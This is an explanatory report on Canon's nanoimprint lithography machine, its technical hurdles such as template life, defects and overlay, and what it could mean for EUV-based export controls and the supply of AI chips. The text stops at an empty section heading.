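# Canon's nanoimprint lithography and the EUV chokepoint in AI compute governance

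## Why AI governance depends on ASML, and how Canon entered the debate

Nanoimprint lithography makes computer chips by pressing a patterned stamp into a soft coating on a silicon disc. The Japanese company Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine for chip production in October 2023. Chipmakers ordinarily print these patterns with light, and for the finest ones they depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Governments that want to influence who gets powerful AI have based part of their policy on that dependence, because a country without ASML's best machines struggles to make the chips used to train AI models. A working alternative from another company would directly affect that policy.

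### How lithography builds a chip

A chip starts as a small patch on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across. The factory, or "fab", builds circuits on the wafer in layers. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), a primer for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the cycle that produces each layer. The fab deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and shines ultraviolet light onto the resist through a photomask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. Developing the resist opens gaps in it, and etching removes the film exposed by these gaps. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and repeats the cycle with a new material and mask. It builds the transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) first, then adds the metal wiring on top. The process takes hundreds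 of steps, but each step treats the whole wafer, so the fab makes trillions of transistors together.

Lithography is the step that puts the pattern into the resist. It limits how small a chip's features can be, and therefore how many transistors fit on a given area. Light of a shorter wavelength generally draws a finer line, so successive generations of machines have moved from 365 nm to 248 nm and then to 193 nm. The best 193 nm machines pass the light through water on its way to the wafer, which sharpens the image further. This is called deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, and only ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon make the machines, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the immersion wavelength, and only ASML sells the machines. A table from the market research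 firm TrendForce (2025) assigns immersion to the chip generations from 45 nm down to 7 nm, and EUV to those from 16 nm down to 3 nm.

The names of those generations, or "nodes", can mislead because they no longer match a length on the chip, as they once did. Grunewald and Phenicie compare them to the labels 4G and 5G for mobile networks. A "5 nm" chip has lines about 15 nm wide, according to Canon. The difference matters when reading Canon's claims, which switch between linewidths and node names.

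A fab without EUV can still print features somewhat smaller than a single immersion exposure allows by building one fine layer from several coarser exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. This costs more, and each added step risks spoiling the wafer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made its first 7 nm chips using only immersion machines. SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, reached volume production in the 7 nm class in 2023, also without EUV. Grunewald and Phenicie acknowledge that high-volume production at 5 nm may also be possible this way, with a substantially lower yield.

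Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. When Samsung and TSMC began mass production at 3 nm, within months of each other, Samsung's reported yield was 10 to 20 percent and TSMC's 60 to 80 percent. If their wafers cost the same to process and hold the same number of chips, a working Samsung chip costs three to eight times as much as a working TSMC chip. One cause of low yield is poor overlay, the error in nanometres in how a new layer lines up with the layers beneath it. If a wire misses its contact, the circuit fails, even if the wire was printed sharply. Multi-patterning requires tighter alignment because the exposures within one layer must also line up with each other.

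### The chokepoint argument

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called photolithography the "primary choke-point" in China's supply of AI chips. A chokepoint here is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that governments can restrict everything downstream by controlling that step.

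Sastry, Heim and colleagues later made the more general case for governing AI through computing power, usually called compute governance, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that an authority can withhold and count. The large installations that frontier AI requires are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues also cite the concentration of the supply chain, with EUV lithography as one example. They propose that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control, a sensible precaution if the concentration might not last.

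Training a frontier AI model takes a great many chips. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000, by a figure that Grunewald and Phenicie cite, and the number is rising. The chips have to be advanced, because older ones do the same work at a much higher cost. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) estimated that a country cut off from all chips at 16 nm and below would be left with chips about five times as costly as 5 nm ones for the same work. With the cutoff at 28 nm the multiple was 13, and at 45 nm it was 25. Mass production at 5 nm requires EUV machines, which only ASML sells, and ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them. A few governments acting together can therefore decide who makes the leading chips. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy pressure from Washington, declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and at the end of 2023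 there were still none in the country.

This works only if the monopoly is hard to break. Khan considers a chokepoint robust when the item is tangible and hard to copy, expensive, dependent on know-how that engineers acquire only by doing the work, and available from very few suppliers. EUV machines fit this description. One already cost more than $100 million in 2019, and each has some 100,000 parts and two kilometres of hosing, according to the longer supply-chain study that CSET (2021) published alongside Khan's brief. ASML sold its first EUV tool in 2010 and needed another decade to make the technology viable for mass production. It also relied on outside help. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* traces the technology to American national laboratories and funding from Intel, and the mirrors and lasers come from the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf. Khan expected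 China to need at least ten years to build a commercial EUV tool.

The weakest link is the one between advanced chips and EUV. Fabs need EUV at 5 nm in the sense that they cannot compete without it, and Khan's own figures show how much room that leaves. If governments controlled only what is needed for 5 nm and below, a country stuck at 7 nm would pay less than twice as much for its computing. He judged that such a narrow control would have a "muted impact" and kept it as a fallback. (The estimate dates from the time when 5 nm was the leading edge. TSMC has since moved to 3 nm, so the penalty for stopping at 7 nm has presumably grown.)

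So Khan also wanted to control immersion machines, where ASML competes with Nikon, a Japanese company like Canon. This is why both of his briefs place the chokepoint in the Netherlands and Japan together. The policy required the Japanese government's cooperation from the beginning, which the convenient shorthand "the ASML monopoly" leaves out.

The lithography market has remained concentrated since then. In July 2025 CSET put the Dutch share at 79 percent for 2024 and the Japanese share at 17 percent. The Dutch share had risen 11 percentage points in five years, and the Japanese share had fallen by about as much. Chinese firms made real gains over the same period in tools for etching, deposition and polishing, but their share of lithography barely moved. The main Chinese supplier, SMEE, had only 4 percent of sales even in 365 nm machines, a technology from the 1980s.

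### Canon's long bet

Canon has sold lithography machines for decades, but never the newer immersion or EUV machines. Its most advanced optical tools use 248 nm light, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes as the state of the art in 2000.

Canon planned to return to the leading edge with nanoimprint lithography, which does not use projected light. It began research on the method in 2004, and from 2009 it developed machines with Molecular Imprints, a company in Austin, Texas, and a large chipmaker that it did not name. Two University of Texas professors, S.V. Sreenivasan and Grant Willson, had founded Molecular Imprints in 2001, according to UT News' *Molecular Imprints Acquired by Canon*. Canon agreed to buy the company in February 2014, completed the purchase on 18 April and renamed it Canon Nanotechnologies, according to a follow-up notice from Canon (2014). In the February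 announcement, Canon (2014) acknowledged that it had yet to enter the market for leading-edge lithography, and described nanoimprint as particularly well suited to memory chips, with logic chips as a future possibility. AI processors are logic chips, although they work alongside large amounts of memory.

According to the trade magazine Bits&Chips, the rest of the industry had meanwhile backed EUV. Canon continued with nanoimprint and launched the FPA-1200NZ2C on 13 October 2023.

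Most of what people have repeated about the machine comes from Canon's launch release, *Nanoimprint lithography semiconductor manufacturing system that covers diverse applications* (2023). Canon gave a minimum linewidth of 14 nm, which it equated with the 5 nm node, and expected improved stamps to reach 10 nm, which it equated with the 2 nm node. It claimed that the machine uses significantly less power than the photolithography machines used for 5 nm chips, because nanoimprint needs no special light source, but it gave no figure. It also wrote that forming a complex pattern in a single imprint "may reduce" the cost of ownership, but it named no price. According to a news report from the following month, relayed by OODA Loop, Canon was still undecided on the price, at a time when an EUV machine cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

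Canon gave a figure for only one of these claims, resolution, which is how fine a line the machine can print. That is the easier part of the problem. Whether a fab can make money depends on how accurately the machine places those lines (overlay), how many chips on each wafer work (yield), and how many wafers it prints per hour (throughput). Canon promised "high-precision alignment" but gave no figures for any of the three.

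The press mostly treated Canon's tool as a challenge to ASML. Shilov (2023), in *Canon Prepares Nanoimprint Lithography Tool To Challenge EUV Scanners*, wrote that it could "theoretically" rival EUV and DUV machines on resolution, a fair reading of the release. In December 2023 Canon's chief executive, Fujio Mitarai, presented the tool as a way for small manufacturers to make advanced chips. TrendForce covered his remarks in *Canon’s Nano-imprint Lithography Reduces Production Costs for Advanced Processes* (2023), under a headline about narrowing the gap with ASML. Fortune (2024) reported in January 2024 that Hiroaki Takeishi, who runs Canon's industrial group, hoped to start shipping that year or the next, "while the market is hot".

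Other coverage focused on China. Mobile World Live reported industry blogger Richard Windsor's view that the ban on EUV exports may have given Canon a reason to commercialise a process it could still sell there. Windsor also expected Washington to close such gaps. The ban can only partly explain Canon's motives, because the research began 15 years before the Dutch decision of 2019 and Canon bought Molecular Imprints five years before it. At most, the ban could have affected when Canon launched the product and how large a market it hoped for.

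Canon's ambitions were modest compared with the headlines. According to Bits&Chips, it talked of selling 10 to 20 machines a year within two to four years. On 26 September 2024 it shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a semiconductor consortium, for research and prototypes (Canon, 2024). SemiAnalysis has since called nanoimprint "the wrong bet" for the company on technical grounds.

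### What AI governance writers made of it

Nanoimprint appeared in this literature before Canon had a product to sell. Khan's 2019 brief mentions it only in an endnote, in the title of an investment article that called Canon's technology a chink in ASML's armour. Thirteen months later, in January 2021, CSET's supply-chain study gave imprint lithography a full paragraph and judged it a "potentially important chokepoint" for China, because it could one day compete with photolithography in mass production. Stamps can in theory produce chips in volume, as photomasks do, but yields were low and there were too many defects. The study named Canon, whose technology Toshiba planned to use for memory chips, but identified an Austrian firm, EV Group, as the main seller of imprint tools for semiconductor work. The whole market for imprint tools was $24 million in 2019, against $3.1 billion for EUV, which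 largely explains why the technology received so little attention.

In his brief of the same month, Khan recommended that governments keep controlling nanoimprint. He noted that it served only niche uses in chipmaking but that future innovations could bring it into high-volume production.

The IAPS primer came out on 14 December 2023, two months after Canon's launch, and is more cursory. Grunewald and Phenicie give nanoimprint one sentence, as an example of an alternative to EUV that could plausibly be used to make chips below 7 nm but that no one was using in volume production. In the same paragraph, they mention Canon only as a maker of older optical machines. They do not connect Canon with nanoimprint or discuss what would follow for export controls if the alternative worked.

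Khan listed five governments that would have to cooperate to control nanoimprint: the United States, Japan, Germany, Sweden and Austria. The list does not include the Netherlands, whose consent is essential for controlling EUV.

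## How Canon's machine prints a layer, and where it falls short

Canon's engineers have released figures for the machine's overlay, throughput and defects since the launch, and so have critics who follow its customers' trials. The two sides disagree most about the lifetime of the template, the quartz stamp that carries the pattern. Most of the problems with nanoimprint arise because the template touches the wafer about a hundred times per layer, whereas a photomask never touches it.

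### One imprint

The machine prints a wafer one field at a time. A field is a 26 by 33 mm rectangle, the same size that optical machines use, and holds one very large chip or several smaller ones. *Nanoimprint Lithography* (Koch and Patel, 2025), a report for SemiAnalysis, describes the printing steps in detail. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026), a talk for Canon's American subsidiary, covers the same steps.

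First an inkjet head takes a third of a second to pass over the field and lay down droplets of liquid resist. The machine varies the droplets to suit the pattern, because the resist has to fill a three-dimensional mould and too little in one spot leaves features unfilled. Optical fabs spin their resist into an even film across the whole wafer, which would work badly here for that reason.

Next the machine lowers the template. Slight gas pressure from behind makes the template's centre bulge by 10 microns, less than the width of a hair, so the centre touches first and contact spreads outwards, pushing excess resist ahead of it. Canon's *The future of semiconductor chips* says trapped air would ruin the imprint, and the bulge presumably also prevents this. The template presses with less than a twentieth of an atmosphere, and capillary action draws the resist into the pattern. Ultraviolet light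 then cures the resist before the template comes off, as Resnick's slides show, because the liquid would not otherwise hold its shape. Canon's article, written for lay readers, puts the cure after the template's removal.

The machine then waits a fraction of a second for the last gaps to fill and makes its final alignment. The template is transparent, so microscopes can image marks on the wafer beside the field through it. Sixteen small actuators grip the template and can shift or warp it. To correct more complicated distortions, a laser steered by tiny mirrors heats selected spots on the template. When the pattern lines up, an ultraviolet flash hardens the resist, the template lifts off in less than a tenth of a second, and the wafer moves to the next field. Etching and the other steps follow as they would after EUV, so a fab would not have to redesign them.

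Koch and Patel estimate that the whole imprint takes about 1.3 seconds. A hundred imprints, plus 10 percent for loading wafers and taking measurements, take roughly 143 seconds per wafer, or 25 wafers an hour. Canon sells the units, or cells, in clusters, and a four-cell system prints 100 wafers an hour. ASML advertises 220 wafers an hour for its leading EUV machine and 330 for DUV. A fab would get less than these best-case rates from any of the machines. Canon's lower throughput is a handicap, but a fab could make up the difference by buying more cells.

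### Copying the template

Templates wear out, so a fab needs many identical ones. An electron-beam writer, which draws the pattern directly, takes at least eight hours to write a modern mask, far too long to make every template that way. Template makers therefore use the writer once, to make a master. They use a special nanoimprint machine to stamp the master's pattern into resist on a blank quartz plate, then etch the pattern into the quartz to make a copy called the submaster. They copy the submaster the same way to make the working templates that go to the fab. Canon's copying machine has a target speed of four templates an hour.

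The master is harder to draw than a photomask because its pattern is printed at full size. An optical machine shrinks the photomask's image to a quarter of its size, so the features on the mask can be four times larger than those on the chip. Koch and Patel estimate that the smallest features on today's most advanced photomasks are about 40 nm wide, while a master for the critical layers of an advanced chip would need features of about 20 nm. Errors are also printed at full size, so a line 2 nm out of place on the master is 2 nm out of place on the chip, compared with 0.5 nm for the same error on a photomask.

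Nanoimprint has some offsetting advantages. The master covers 26 by 33 mm, while a photomask for the same field covers 104 by 132 mm, so the master may take less time to write. Resnick also points out that the template carries the pattern the fab wants, while photomask designers have to calculate distortions to compensate for the optics.

Copying the master seems to work well. Resnick compared three copies of one master and found features within about 1.2 nm of their intended positions, with the copies differing from each other by about 0.4 nm. Widths were less consistent, with holes 17 nm across varying by as much as 1.7 nm, a tenth of their size.

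In December 2025, Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), a Japanese company that has developed these templates since 2003, announced a finer one with lines 10 nm wide (DNP, 2025). DNP first writes a coarser pattern with the electron beam, then doubles the number of lines by depositing and etching films, as fabs already do on wafers. It equates the result with the "1.4 nm generation" of logic chips, although Canon had equated the same linewidth with the 2 nm node. The release shows that a template this fine can be made, but it gives no defect count, and DNP says the template can replace only "a portion" of the EUV process. DNP has begun evaluation work and aims for mass production in 2027. Its sales target for nanoimprint in the 2030 financial year is 4 billion yen (roughly $25 million), less than a quarter of the price of one EUV machine.

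### How long a template lasts

Koch and Patel regard template life as the main problem and doubt that it can be solved. The template's features are a few nanometres across and fragile, and the machine presses them into resist and pulls them out about once a second. Some snap off, leaving a gap in the pattern and a loose particle. Koch and Patel report that customers trying the machine get about 50 wafers from a template, and that Canon claims more than ten times as many.

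At 25 wafers an hour, a cell wears out a template with a 50-wafer life every two hours. A four-cell system running around the clock would use 48 templates a day. Resnick's slides list a longer template life of 80 "lots" without defining the term. Chipmakers usually move wafers in batches of 25, which would make it 2,000 wafers.

| Whose figure | Wafers per template | Running time at 25 wafers an hour |
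|---|---|---|
| Customers, according to Koch and Patel | about 50 | 2 hours |
| Canon, according to Koch and Patel | more than 500 | more than 20 hours |
| Resnick, assuming 25 wafers a lot | 2,000 | 80 hours |
| A photomask, according to Koch and Patel | well over 100,000 | more than 4,000 hours |

It is hard to know whom to believe, because Koch and Patel do not say which customers reported 50 wafers or on what pattern, and Canon has a product to sell. The two sides may also mean different things by a worn-out template. Resnick's slide lists the 80 lots next to a rise in defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, apparently the point at which Canon would retire the template. A field covers 8.6 square centimetres, so by then the template has picked up nearly one new defect, on average, which it prints in every field. A flash memory maker might tolerate this, but a company making processors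 so large that only one fits in a field could lose every chip.

Canon's figures suggest that something other than dust inside the machine is destroying customers' templates. Canon aims for no more than one stray particle per 2,500 wafers, and Resnick reports that several machines now meet that target. If that dust were destroying the templates, they would last for thousands of wafers. Features may instead be breaking as the template peels away, or the wafers may be arriving dirty. The second explanation has some support. At a 2024 conference of SPIE, the optics society, Canon's Toshihiro Ifuku said most of the defects in Canon's evaluation were already on the wafers when they entered the machine, according to SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*. Cleaner wafers would then help, but a fab's wafers go through many other processes before each imprint, and the customer would have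 to keep them that clean.

A short life also makes templates hard to inspect. Fabs check a photomask before first use because it would print any flaw in it into every field. The check is slow and expensive, but it is worthwhile because a photomask costs $100,000 to more than $1 million and works for months. Koch and Patel estimate that checking a template would take about as long as the template lasts in production. Each four-cell system would then need four inspection machines, and a single modern fab would need roughly the world's annual output of them. This argument depends heavily on the 50-wafer figure. If a check takes two hours and a template lasts 80 hours, one inspection machine could serve 40 cells.

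Even then, someone would need an inspection machine that works. *Required metrology and inspection for nanoimprint lithography* (Asano, Abe and colleagues, 2017) reported an optical tool that was fast enough and could find defects smaller than 10 nm on template copies. Nine years later, Resnick is less optimistic, writing that optical inspection is fast enough but misses too much, and that electron-beam inspection is too slow despite seeing enough detail. A fab also can't count on repairing the defects it finds. The best repair work that Resnick cites dates from 2008 and used a 32 nm pattern, and repair at finer pitches is "largely untested".

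Koch and Patel expect fabs to inspect the master carefully and check only a sample of the copies. Working out how large the sample needs to be would take months or years of trial production.

### Defects

Some defects are random. The resist fails to fill a feature, or a thin line of hardened resist collapses, and the next field comes out fine. Others come from damage to the template and repeat in every field until someone notices. By then, the fab may have scrapped wafers worth millions of dollars.

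Resnick's slides include 32 measurements of defect density over five months. The highest was 0.03 defects per square centimetre, which Canon considers good enough for mass production of 3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives. That is progress for a technique that CSET judged too defect-prone in 2021. But the test pattern had lines somewhere between 20 and 30 nm wide, so the result does not cover the 14 nm lines that Canon advertises.

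It also does not carry over to processors. Hogan (2025) explains in *Other lithography approaches offer alternatives* that memory makers build spare circuits into each chip to replace broken ones, whereas a single defect can ruin a logic chip. At 0.03 defects per square centimetre, a large processor of 8 square centimetres has about a one in five chance of having a defect in one layer. If a fab printed ten layers this way, about nine chips in ten would have at least one defect. This overstates the loss, since some defects do no harm and 0.03 was Canon's worst reading. Still, a fab would need far cleaner printing for AI processors than for flash.

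The customers' complaints are mostly about defects too. Koch and Patel collected remarks from conference talks by the memory makers Kioxia and Micron, including "Defects are the biggest weakness for nanoimprint". At the 2025 SPIE conference, Micron's Tomohiro Iwaki again named defects, both random and repeating, as the biggest issue, and said that template life was too short. Iwaki was more hopeful than Koch and Patel about a remedy but gave no date for one. Hogan reports that Iwaki thinks reducing defects would also make templates last longer, and that engineers could reduce them by changing the template's surface, filtering particles out of the resist or making the template easier to peel away.

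### Overlay

Koch and Patel judge Canon's overlay error to be about four times too large. They do not name a target, but Canon promises an overlay of 4 nm or better on its *FPA-1200NZ2C* product page, so their target is presumably about 1 nm.

The machine aligns layers more accurately than its specification requires. Resnick reports an average of 2.4 nm in one direction and 2.2 nm in the other when aligning an imprinted layer to one printed by an immersion machine. These figures are the mean error plus three standard deviations, so nearly every point on the wafer should be at least that accurate. But even on the best wafer, one point was off by 6.3 nm.

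Whether this overlay error is acceptable depends on the chip. In a 2024 Canon paper, *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing*, Shudo, Torii and colleagues put the tolerance for critical layers of DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 15 to 20 percent of the width of the finest lines. For 14 nm lines that is 2.1 to 2.8 nm, and Canon's averages fall within that range. Iwaki agreed in 2024 that overlay already met Micron's general requirements at its tightest spacing. The overlay objection therefore looks weaker for memory than Koch and Patel make it, but it still holds for the most advanced logic because Canon would have to halve its error to reach 1 nm.

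That may take a redesign. ASML's machines have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while printing another. Canon's cell has a single stage and reads marks only at the corners of each field as it prints. ASML's machines read about ten times as many marks, spread over the whole wafer, and can correct more complicated distortions. Koch and Patel consider this fixable, unlike template life.

### Who has machines, and for what

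Canon does not claim that anyone is using nanoimprint in volume production yet. Its results presentation of 27 July, *2026年第2四半期 決算説明会* (2026), reported that Canon had shipped another nanoimprint machine in June to a customer already evaluating the technology, and that work had moved on to trial production with customers' own wafers. Several unnamed customers were taking part, and Canon was aiming for volume use in 2027. By late October the June machine was set up and the trials were progressing, according to 日本時事新聞's *キヤノン、ArFドライ露光装置を24年ぶり投入* (2026). Canon's second-quarter results list 48 machines sold to chipmakers, all of them optical.

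The known trials are mostly for memory. Kioxia and Micron have both tested the technology, either in their own research fabs or by running wafers with Canon. Micron is interested in using nanoimprint to save money on less demanding DRAM layers, while keeping EUV for the rest. Iwaki said in 2024 that the process could print a pitch of 40 nm, with lines and gaps each about 20 nm wide, which puts it between DUV and EUV. That is well short of the 14 nm in Canon's advertising. The machine at the Texas Institute for Electronics is for research. Intel supplied some of the data in Resnick's talk, so it has probably tried some of Canon's imprint technology, though the slides do not show which.

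虎嗅网's *绕开DUV的中国答卷* (2026), a Chinese article from June, states that Samsung used nanoimprint to mass-produce 176-layer flash memory in 2020. The claim remains unconfirmed. The article credits a report by the consultancy CCID and cites nothing from Samsung. Just before making the claim, it describes earlier use at Samsung and a few other firms as internal testing only. The date is also odd, because Canon describes the machine it launched in October 2023 as the first commercial nanoimprint system for making semiconductors. The article also says Canon's machine is already in high-volume production, which Canon's results contradicted a month later.

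Nanoimprint may find its first steady business outside the most advanced chips. In *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon*, van Gerven (2025) accepts the SemiAnalysis critique but sees room for the method in older chips, sensors and metalenses, which are flat lenses with nanoscale surface patterns. Canon has already made such lenses with the machine. Canon (2026) also announced a process that adapts the technique to flatten a wafer's surface between layers by spreading droplets under an unpatterned glass plate. The equipment is due in 2027, and fabs could use it alongside EUV.

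Canon also has a new optical machine to sell while its nanoimprint trials continue. On 24 November 2026 it announced the FPA-6300AS6, which uses 193 nm light from an argon-fluoride laser, and said it would take orders from early December. It is Canon's first new machine of this type in 24 years. The announcement supersedes Koch and Patel's October 2025 statement that nanoimprint was the only thing on Canon's roadmap beyond its 248 nm optical machines. The FPA-6300AS6 is a dry machine, not an immersion one, and is meant for memory, power chips and sensors. Canon specifies a resolution of 65 nm, which is far too coarse for the critical layers of an AI processor.

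## What nanoimprint could add to the supply of AI chips

ASML cannot build EUV machines as fast as chipmakers want them. In October 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). If Canon's machines could do some of the work of EUV machines, chipmakers might make more AI chips than ASML's output allows.

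### How many EUV machines a gigawatt takes

In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel argued that ASML would become the tightest limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029. Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis and co-wrote its critique of nanoimprint. The industry measures large AI installations by the electricity they draw, so he started with one gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's 2026 generation, and calculated how many wafers they would require. A 3 nm wafer goes through lithography about 70 times, and 20 of those passes use EUV.

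| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes per wafer | Total EUV passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | at most 20 | at most 0.12 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 | about 0.8 million |

Patel gives the wafer counts, the 3 nm figures and a total of about 2 million passes. The split between 5 nm and DRAM follows from assuming that a 5 nm wafer needs no more EUV than a 3 nm one.

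An EUV machine processes about 75 wafers an hour in practice and runs 90 percent of the time, so it makes some 590,000 wafer passes a year. At that rate, a gigawatt of AI chips occupies about three and a half machines for a year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030. Fabs had 250 to 300 at the time, so they would have about 700 by 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if none of the machines made chips for phones or laptops.

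According to Patel, that ceiling is high enough for the roughly 52 gigawatts a year that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants by the end of the decade. It would constrain companies only if several of them wanted that much at once, which Patel expects. Elon Musk has talked of 100 gigawatts a year.

ASML now plans to expand faster than Patel forecast. In July ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 for the year, planned to add 30 percent for 2027, and was considering another 30 percent for 2028. That would bring capacity to roughly 110, two years ahead of Patel's date. The faster schedule raises the ceiling only a little, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will be older. If output reached 110 in 2028 and stayed there, fabs would have about 755 machines by the end of 2030, enough for some 215 gigawatts a year. Patel also left out improvements to the machines,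 which could raise the ceiling as much as the extra units would.

Analysts disagree about what limits ASML's output. Patel blames its suppliers, above all Zeiss, where he guesses that fewer than a thousand specialists make the mirrors. After meeting ASML's finance chief in September, JPMorgan's analysts named assembly speed as the limit and ruled out the supply chain, according to KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*, a Reuters story. ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven the same month. If JPMorgan's analysts are right, more factory space would ease the shortage fairly soon, and Canon would have less time to exploit it.

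### Replacing EUV with nanoimprint

Patel's figures allow a rough estimate of how much nanoimprint equipment the same gigawatt would require. The estimate assumes that Canon's machine could print every EUV layer, though its present overlay is not accurate enough to do this for advanced logic.

An EUV machine is advertised at 220 wafers an hour and Canon's four-cell system at 100, so it takes 2.2 Canon systems to match one EUV machine, or seven to eight per gigawatt. That figure may be too high. Patel estimates that EUV machines manage only about a third of their advertised rate, partly because difficult layers need a longer exposure, and nanoimprint has no such penalty. If Canon's system printed 100 wafers an hour and ran 90 percent of the time, two or three per gigawatt would be enough. But seven to eight is the safer figure, because the practical rate is unknown, as Koch and Patel caution,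 and a cell that wears out a template every two hours would keep stopping for a new one.

Canon has talked of selling 10 to 20 machines a year. If each were a four-cell system, a year's sales would add enough capacity to make 1.3 to 2.6 gigawatts of chips annually. The 65 EUV machines ASML planned for 2026 would add more than 18 gigawatts.

The 2 million passes would also use up 40,000 templates if each lasted 50 wafers, as customers report, or 4,000 if each lasted the 500 wafers Canon claims. Copying them looks manageable, since one copying machine running at Canon's target speed could make about 35,000 a year. Inspecting them is harder, because at two hours each, 40,000 templates would occupy nine inspection machines all year for every gigawatt. If templates lasted 500 wafers, one inspection machine would be enough.

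Canon's machine might work better for older kinds of chip, which have looser tolerances, but counting wafers would overstate how much computing power these chips add. A large AI model runs on many chips at once, often hundreds. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. Older chips have larger transistors, so each chip does less computing and more of the data has to travel over the slower links. Patel gave this as a reason not to expect much from reviving 7 nm production, though he conceded that a revival could happen if computing became scarce enough.

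### Whether a cheaper machine means cheaper chips

Koch and Patel estimate that a four-cell system costs about a tenth as much as an EUV machine. After allowing for its lower speed, they estimate that its machine cost per wafer is a quarter of EUV's. Patel puts lithography at about 30 percent of the cost of an advanced logic wafer. If nanoimprint cut the entire lithography cost by three quarters, the wafer would be 22.5 percent cheaper. This is an upper bound, because fabs print about 50 of the 70 layers on DUV machines, which are already cheaper than EUV machines.

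The cost of templates reduces what nanoimprint would save. An EUV machine bought for $350 million and written off over five years costs about $118 a pass at Patel's working rate, and nanoimprint would save roughly $89 of that. To preserve any saving, a template that lasts 50 wafers has to cost less than about $4,400, and one that lasts 500 wafers less than about $44,000. Template copies should be much cheaper than a $100,000 photomask, but Koch and Patel found "template cost and lifetime" listed as a challenge in the customers' conference talks. The customers also suggested that features below 20 nm would need line-doubling of the kind DNP uses on its templates, which would add to the cost.

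Yield, the share of chips that work, matters more than any of this. A saving of 22.5 percent disappears if yield falls from 80 to 62 percent, and at Canon's published defect densities the yield of large processors would fall much further than that.

AI companies would gain far more from additional chips than from cheaper ones, because even the full saving from nanoimprint would hardly change the price of computing. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, estimate that one EUV machine can produce more than $650 million of finished wafers a year. On that estimate, the wafers for a one-gigawatt data centre cost roughly $2.3 billion, less than a twentieth of the data centre's price, and nanoimprint would cut the total bill by about 1 percent.

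A small manufacturer that bought Canon's machine to make advanced chips would still need the rest of the fab, which accounts for about 70 percent of the wafer's cost and takes two to three years to build. It would also need a process of thousands of steps tuned to work together. A perfectly printed line is no use if etching leaves its edges rough. Patel thought Musk could build the clean room for the Terafab, his planned giant fab, in a year or two but could not develop the process quickly. Only TSMC, Intel and Samsung do this work at the leading edge, and in Patel's view Intel and Samsung "aren't even that great at it". The likely customers for nanoimprint are therefore companies that already make chips.

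### Freeing EUV machines by way of memory

Canon's known trials are mostly with memory makers, which suggests a narrower way for nanoimprint to add to the supply of AI chips. If nanoimprint printed memory, the EUV machines now used for memory could make processors instead. Whether this works depends on the kind of memory.

Flash is the easier target for nanoimprint because it tolerates more defects. But flash makers gain capacity by stacking cells and can print them with DUV, so imprinting flash would free up few if any EUV machines. AI data centres also need much less flash than DRAM.

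Nanoimprint could increase the supply of AI chips by taking over EUV passes in DRAM production. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips and stores only a quarter to a third as much data per unit of wafer area as ordinary DRAM. Patel estimates that memory takes about a third of the big technology companies' capital spending, and that DRAM accounts for about 0.8 million of the 2 million EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of AI computing capacity. If nanoimprint took over all the DRAM passes, the same EUV machines could support about two thirds more AI chips. If it replaced EUV on only one layer per DRAM wafer, the increase would be about 9 percent.

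Even the smaller gain is uncertain. Micron is considering nanoimprint for less demanding layers, many of which it would presumably otherwise print on immersion machines, so the switch would free immersion capacity. That has some value, since ASML is also expanding immersion output by 30 percent for 2027. The switch would ease the EUV shortage only if it kept a DRAM maker from later moving more layers to EUV.

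Memory makers are also short of fab space. They lost money in 2023 and stopped adding fabs, and Patel expects no significant new ones before late 2027 or 2028. Until then there is "nowhere to put the tools", and Canon's tools need clean-room space like any others. Memory makers are still buying a lot of equipment. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of ASML's July call with investors, puts the growth in ASML's sales of memory-related systems this year at more than 75 percent.

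Canon's target of volume use in 2027 would fit that schedule if the trials succeed. But the opportunity may not last, because DRAM makers plan to stack their cells, as flash makers do, by the end of the decade or soon after. Each EUV pass would then yield many more bits.

### Substrate and xLight

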